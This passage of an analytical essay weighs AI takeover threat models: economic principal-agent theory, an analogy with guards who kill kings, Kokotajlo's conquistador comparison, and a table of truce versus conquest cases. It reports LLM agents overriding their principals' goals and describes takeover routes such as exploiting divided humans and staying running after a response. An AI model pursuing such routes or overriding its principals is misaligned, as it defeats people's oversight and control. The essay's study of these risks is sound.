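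Hanson replied that critics can make the same complaint about any theory, since every model rests on assumptions. He thinks anyone who says AI is radically different has to show why. His reply is partly fair, and Carlier and Davidson agree that new models could help estimate how much wealth AI agents might gain. They also suggest that people would stop using AI systems that they could not hold to agreements. This would protect people only if they could still stop after the first serious breach.

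Later researchers have taken up the idea. Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment on Hanson's post, found that agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming by AI agents combines hidden information with conflicting goals, a combination economists already know how to analyse. This work helps describe the problem, but it does not provide the missing evidence about principals who are much less capable than their agents.

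Carlier and Davidson think that security may offer a closer comparison than economics, because guards have sometimes killed the kings they were protecting. A guard needs a weapon, access and some reason to expect that he will survive, but he doesn't have to be cleverer than the king. AI agents with administrator rights over a company's computers already have the access. They would still need a way to keep running afterwards, because the company, unlike a murdered king, could respond by cutting the power.

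### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque set out in 1506 to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had largely succeeded.

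Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about these conquests for AI Impacts, takes them as evidence that a small force can quickly conquer a large region with only a moderate advantage. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, but people could still kill them, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. The invaders also knew little about the places they attacked and spent much of their time fighting each other. Kokotajlo credits their success to better technology and cunning strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that a fairly small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable conditions without a miraculous weapon.

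Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian, and his readers objected that European diseases were responsible for the conquests. The objection is strong for Peru, where an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the survivors were fighting a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox reached Mexico only with the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, who had already taken the emperor hostage. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

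Disease explains more of Pizarro's victory if it disrupted the survivors' ability to organize than if it only reduced their numbers. If it killed nine people in ten, an invader outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one, and his victory would still need explaining. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders can leave an army unable to use its remaining soldiers. In that case, Pizarro's success shows what a small force can do to a state that has already broken down, which is less surprising.

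Local allies matter even more for the comparison with AI. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Kokotajlo accepts this and suggests imagining people with AI advisers defeating other people, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge, much as the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and ruled them too.

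The comparison with the conquests applies to AI only if its opponents are divided, its allies underestimate it, and it is skilled enough to exploit both. People are certainly divided, and some governments would probably accept an AI's help against their enemies. It is less certain that an AI would have the skill. Kokotajlo himself says the invaders had practice, because the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations and Pizarro could copy Cortés. No AI system has practised taking over a country. Kokotajlo thinks superior intelligence might make up for this, but the conquests provide no evidence that it would.

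His examples are also successes. He argues that they weren't exceptions among many failures, but Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. One reader asked why small groups don't conquer weak countries today if it is so easy, and suggested that powerful states would punish them. The Aztecs had no such outside protection, but an AI that seized one country would still have to deal with the others. Kokotajlo says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that he has since read more history and that his overall opinion has not changed.

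### Do opponents usually reach a truce?

Unequal parties can settle a conflict without one conquering the other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because having the monkeys nearby helps the wolves catch rodents. People swim away from jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. Criminal gangs often divide up a city because they would lose more in a war than they would gain. If most conflicts end like this, the argument goes, a conflict with AI probably will too. A more capable machine could destroy people more easily, but it could also avoid them or trade with them more easily.

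How peaceful the record looks depends on which cases are counted. Most pairs of species hardly affect each other, so a list that includes pairs like people and plankton will look peaceful. The useful cases are those in which the stronger party wanted something the weaker one needed. Outcomes in those cases are much worse, as they were for the animals of cleared rainforests. Even a peaceful outcome may be a takeover, with machines keeping people in comfort as people keep domestic cats.

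People who expect a worse outcome choose examples from conquest and from invasive species. The conditions behind the peaceful and the violent cases differ:

| Case | What would have to be true of AI | Is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and gelada monkeys | Each side gains from leaving the other alone | Yes at present, because people maintain the hardware |
| People and bees, which pollinate crops | The weaker side does a job that is costly to replace | Yes for now, but better robots would change this |
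| People and jellyfish | The two sides seldom need the same space or resources | Doubtful, since both would need land and electricity |
| Rabbits released in Australia | The newcomer multiplies faster than anything can check it | Partly; copying is fast, but each copy needs computing that somebody owns |
| British settlement of Australia | The stronger side wants the land and can manage without the people on it | Not yet |
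| The Manchu conquest of China | A state in crisis lets a stronger outsider in to help | Possible, because governments could hand over control in an emergency |

Of these cases, the Manchu conquest required the smallest gap in ability between the two sides. In 1644 rebels had taken Beijing, and the Chinese general Wu Sangui let Manchu troops through the Great Wall to help him defeat them. The Manchus defeated the rebels, then kept the capital and ruled China until 1912. People would already have given an AI system in a similar position its access, so it would not have to break in or hide a headquarters. People could reduce the danger by deciding beforehand what they would never hand over and how they would take back the rest.
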